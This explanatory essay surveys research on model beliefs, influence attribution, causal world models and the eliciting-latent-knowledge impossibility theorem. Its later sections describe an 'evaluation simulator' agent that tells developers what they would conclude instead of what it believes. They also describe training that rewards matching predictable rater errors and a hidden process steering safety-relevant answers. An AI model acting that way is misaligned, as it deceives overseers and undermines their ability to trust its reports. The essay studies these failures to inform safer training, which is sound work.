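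Knowing whether an answer came from the prompt or from training helps identify risky answers. When a model needed to recall a fact but relied on a misleading passage, errors rose by up to about 70%. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source. An answer from training may repeat a false claim in the training data, and the probe does not identify which document the answer came from. It only distinguishes information in the prompt from information learned in training.

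### Training a model to name what it relied on

A developer can also measure the influence of a piece of information by removing it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with suggestions from users. If a model gave the suggested answer, they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer came up at most once, and as not influential if it came up three or four times, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. They left out cases where it came up twice.

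The models had to end each response by naming any information their answer depended on. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of suggestions that made no difference that it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them named at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference, so it scored only 0.53.

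The training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to produce its own labels. It keeps the model's reasoning and answer, replaces only the final statement with a correct one, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training on the same questions the frontier models answered.

| Model | All answers | Answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
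| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

The last column is more important because a model could do fairly well overall by naming the user whenever their answers match, but this rule scores 0.50 on answers that agree. On a smaller test set, the trained models, including a fourth based on Llama, scored 0.85 to 0.90 overall.

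Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning was not enough. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in its reasoning in the smaller test but 0.50 in its final statement, which is the part users see.

The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. CREDIT trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The model also improved on information attached to the question as metadata, from 0.51 to 0.75, but barely improved on notes in the system prompt. When Zhou and colleagues trained it only on user suggestions, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing.

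CREDIT makes influence visible but does not reduce it. The removal test misses information that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, and it is practical only for information in a prompt. To check the influence of a newspaper report in the training data, a developer would have to retrain the model without the report or find a good approximation.

### Does one belief explain many answers?

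In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for beliefs in what models do, without examining their internal activity. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions about the same unknown fact, including how likely it was, what decision to make, and whether to take a bet.

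If the model has a belief about the fact, a single number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder treat that number, z, as a latent variable between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

log-odds of "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of z), with β > 0.

Each question has its own α and β, but z is the same for all questions about one case. They inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Using two latent numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, simply asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

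They also described the same choice in different ways. Acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept the bet than to act on the stated threshold. The strongest model showed little of this difference.

Beliefs also changed as a model reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about each case and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in the probabilities within a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had written before giving them. A single probe reading could therefore miss a belief the model forms later in the same response.

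This is good evidence that "belief" usefully describes how capable models behave in such tasks, but it does not show that they treat claims sceptically. A model that accepted a false statement in a patient's record without question could still answer all 16 questions consistently.

### Telling a belief from a fact

A system that treats statements as evidence must also be able to represent that someone believes a claim without itself accepting or rejecting the claim. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. In one task, a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even though the claim is false. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, averaged 92.1% accuracy on this task when the user's belief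 was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief was someone else's, they averaged 80.7%.

What the models had learned in training overrode what they had just been told. This is the opposite of adopting a user's mistake, but in both cases the model confuses a claim with a fact. These models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Both halves could be true, but it is odd to assert them together, because asserting something implies that you believe it. It stops being odd if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. The models' judgements mostly fit this pattern. With reasoning on, the reading context made them 53 percentage points more likely to accept the sentence, compared with 6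 points for an ordinary sentence.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the models were reasoning about the speaker. They described a speaker whose evidence shows that the gate is closed but who believes it is open. Asked what this person would say, the models chose only "the gate is not closed". But when asked who might have said the odd sentence, they included this person. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned Moore, the philosopher who described the paradox, and applied a known rule about it. Recalling a rule works for a famous example but is less likely to help with an ordinary report whose author has an undisclosed motive.

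## Does a causal model of the world guarantee true answers?

A causal model does not guarantee true answers. A system that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, but training can still lead it to give the answers its evaluators would accept instead of the ones that model supports.

### What an agent must know to adapt

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the causal structure relevant to its goal. An agent here is anything that makes a decision in pursuit of a goal, including a classifier that chooses labels.

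The setting consists of environment variables with causal links between them, a single decision, and a utility, which is a number measuring how good the outcome is. The agent observes some of the variables before it decides. Its decision affects the utility but not the environment, just as a forecast does not change the weather. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

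An outside force then changes the environment. It can set a variable to a fixed value, transform it in some other way (such as adding 5 degrees to every temperature), or apply one of several such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility.

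The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent decides whether to reserve an intensive-care bed for a patient. If it reserves one, it gains 4 points if the patient develops a complication and loses 1 point otherwise. We know these values but can't see any patient's outcome, and we want to know how a drug affects the risk of a complication.

1. Tell the agent that every patient gets the drug. If the risk of a complication is then p, reserving a bed gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average. Suppose the agent reserves one.
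2. Find a change that makes the opposite decision best. For example, if somebody has prevented all complications, reserving a bed loses 1 point.
3. Tell the agent that the first change happens with probability q and the second one otherwise. Reserving a bed now gains q(5p − 1) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1 points.
4. Vary q until the decision switches, which happens when 5pq = 1. If it switches at q = 0.4, then p = 0.5.

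We then repeat the procedure for patients who don't get the drug. If the decision now switches at q = 0.8, their risk is 0.25, so the drug raises the risk by 25 percentage points. This is a causal effect because both figures give the risk when someone outside the system decides who gets the drug. Richens and Everitt recover the whole diagram in a similar way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back through their causes.

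The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version of their result for near-optimal agents. Suppose the agent's decisions score up to 0.1 points below the best ones. It may then switch anywhere between q = 0.36 and q = 0.44, and our estimate of p will be between 0.45 and 0.56. If the loss is at most 0.05 points, the estimate will be between 0.48 and 0.53. When the loss is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it. We might still miss weak causal links, such as a drug that raises the risk by only two percentage points.

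Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that adapts equally well must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that passive data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. An agent cannot become this adaptable if its training data and built-in assumptions leave the causes undetermined. Richens and Everitt's result concerns the information in the agent's decisions, so it does not show that the agent could describe the causal diagram if asked.

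### Many goals instead of many environments

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment the same and varied the goal. Their agent sees the complete state of its environment and changes it by acting. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a broken machine. When the agent must choose between two incompatible goals, its choice is evidence of which one it is more likely to achieve. With enough such choices, one can estimate the probability of each action's possible results.

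Longer goals require more accurate knowledge. Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to 101 steps. If an outcome's true probability is 50%, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices to within 10 percentage points. With goals of up to 401 steps, the maximum error falls to 5 points. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to learn these probabilities.

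Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose smoke and the sound of a fire alarm always occur together in a building. A robot can plan its work there if it knows how its actions affect the two together. It needs to know which one causes the other only if somebody changes the environment, for instance by disconnecting the alarm.

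Neither theorem covers systems that cope with only a few changes to their environment, and every system in use today is probably of this kind. Richens and Everitt expect such a system to have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it or show how much. It may have very little. The cow classifier that added up greenness and fences worked equally well in both countries without using any information about the animal.

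### The weather reporter

Even if a system has an accurate causal model, its developers still have to get it to report what it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define it as finding a training method that produces a capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about variables its developers can't observe.

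An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest but wrong decision. Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. In that case, a good causal model leads to true answers if the agent is honest.

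The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about these against the measurements, but they can't check its answers about sunshine, because nobody measures it. The AI can still make a good guess, since sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can only reward it for agreeing with their own guess.

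To see how this can go wrong, suppose the developers call a day sunny if the report shows no rain and a temperature above 15 degrees, and they happen to be right on every training day. One agent learns to give its own best guess about sunshine. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, learns to answer with what it predicts the developers would conclude. Later, the rain gauge jams at zero, and the agents find out but the developers don't.

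| | Training days | Warm, rainy day with a jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' judgement | Always right | Sunny |
| Honest agent | Always right | Not sunny |
| Evaluation simulator | Always right | Sunny |

The two agents get the same score in training and may have the same causal model, from which both can infer that the day is probably not sunny. They differ only in whether they report the weather or the developers' opinion of it. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to check code. Even if every label is correct, the agent may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which will be wrong for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

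### What the theorem rules out

The impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- Training rewards the agent for agreeing with an evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that behave optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

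Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

The proof uses two possible goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there. The method could therefore produce an agent with the second goal, which will give a false answer when the evaluator is wrong.

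"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some agents than others that score equally well. If developers knew that their method tended to produce honest agents, the third condition would fail. But good training scores can't provide the evidence they would need to know this.

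Imperfect feedback makes the problem worse. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that behaves optimally in training is dishonest. For example, if the developers always mistook cold, sunny days for cloudy ones, an agent could get full marks only by repeating the mistake. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent can't predict them. Human ratings often contain predictable errors, such as a preference for longer answers, and a more capable agent will be better at predicting them.

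Asking for probabilities instead of single answers doesn't solve the problem either. Some scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score for stating their actual probabilities, but applying these rules requires someone to find out the true outcome.

### Using more than the agent's answers

The theorem does not rule out training methods that use the model's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. In the weather example, only the evaluation simulator has to work out what the developers would conclude, so a probe that detected this reasoning could distinguish the simulator from the honest agent.

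Such a probe is hard to train. If the labels come from days that the developers judged correctly, a probe for sunshine and a probe for the developers' opinion fit them equally well. Some truth probes failed similarly by tracking Alice's opinion. Examples where opinion and truth differ would help, but somebody has to find out the truth in those cases. Rewarding a model for a probe's reading could also change the model's internal activity in a way that improves the reading without making its answers more honest.

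Another approach is to ignore what the agent says and infer its knowledge from its decisions, as in the hospital-bed example. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models this way when an AI system knows more about its environment than its supervisor does. But we have to know the agent's goal. Suppose it values a reserved bed at 9 points if there is a complication, while we still assume 4. If the drug's true risk is 50%, the agent's decision will switch at q = 0.2, and we will wrongly conclude that every patient who gets the drug develops a complication. We don't know the goal of an agent trained on feedback. The 2025 result also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, so it does not cover hidden variables such as sunshine.

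### Would a preference for simplicity help?

A preference for simpler solutions would also make the training method less neutral between the honest agent and the evaluation simulator. Suppose training works like Bayesian inference, with a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to describe a solution. Both solutions fit the feedback equally well, so the odds between them depend only on the prior. A ten-bit difference in length gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter solution, whether or not it is the honest one.

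Friedl and colleagues do not analyse this possibility, and it is hard to tell which solution is simpler. The simulator has to model the evaluators as well as the world, which adds complexity. But a system trained on human writing probably has to model people's opinions anyway. The developers' rule about rain and temperature is also very short, while specifying which part of a detailed world model corresponds to "sunny" may take a long description. The cow and camel example also showed that we cannot count on neural networks to choose the intended solution.

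### The reply from the Scientist AI authors

The Scientist AI would use both a prior that favours short descriptions and data that separate claims from facts. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues published their reply to the 2021 version of the problem in July 2026, a month after the theorem appeared. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

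The system separates claims from facts, so a user can ask whether a drug is safe instead of what people would say about it. It uses the same language for facts it has observed and facts it has to infer. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect it to interpret questions correctly even when the training data contain no direct answer.

The system also has to base its answers on explicit statements, such as "the rain gauge had jammed", and estimate the probability of each statement. If an explanation does not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises this.

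Bengio and colleagues call this a partial mitigation and say the problem "is not fully resolved". The system might have internal representations that it can't express as statements. In principle, a hidden process could produce mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

It is not obvious how the theorem applies to this design, because training fits a fixed dataset and no evaluator scores the system's answers. But Friedl and colleagues base it on a more general result about any two goals that lead to the same best behaviour in training. The Scientist AI faces a similar ambiguity where there are no measurements, because a variable meant to represent a fact may fit the data equally well if it represents public opinion instead.

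Better measurements can reduce this ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. He found it one degree from the calculated position. Similarly, developers could install a sunshine recorder to check the weather reporter's answers. But they will probably never be able to check some facts, and the theorem applies even if the evaluator would be wrong in only one situation.

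Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantees do not require a complete solution. The disasters they consider would require either very large errors or many coordinated ones, such as repeatedly judging dangerous actions to be safe. They expect few possible predictors to make such errors, and their training method does not directly reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

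This argument offers little protection against ordinary false answers. If the system mistakes public opinion about one drug for fact, that is an uncoordinated honest mistake, which Bengio and colleagues exclude from the guarantee. Their reason to expect correct answers to such questions is a separate argument, which relies on the untested premise that facts will explain the data better than opinions do.
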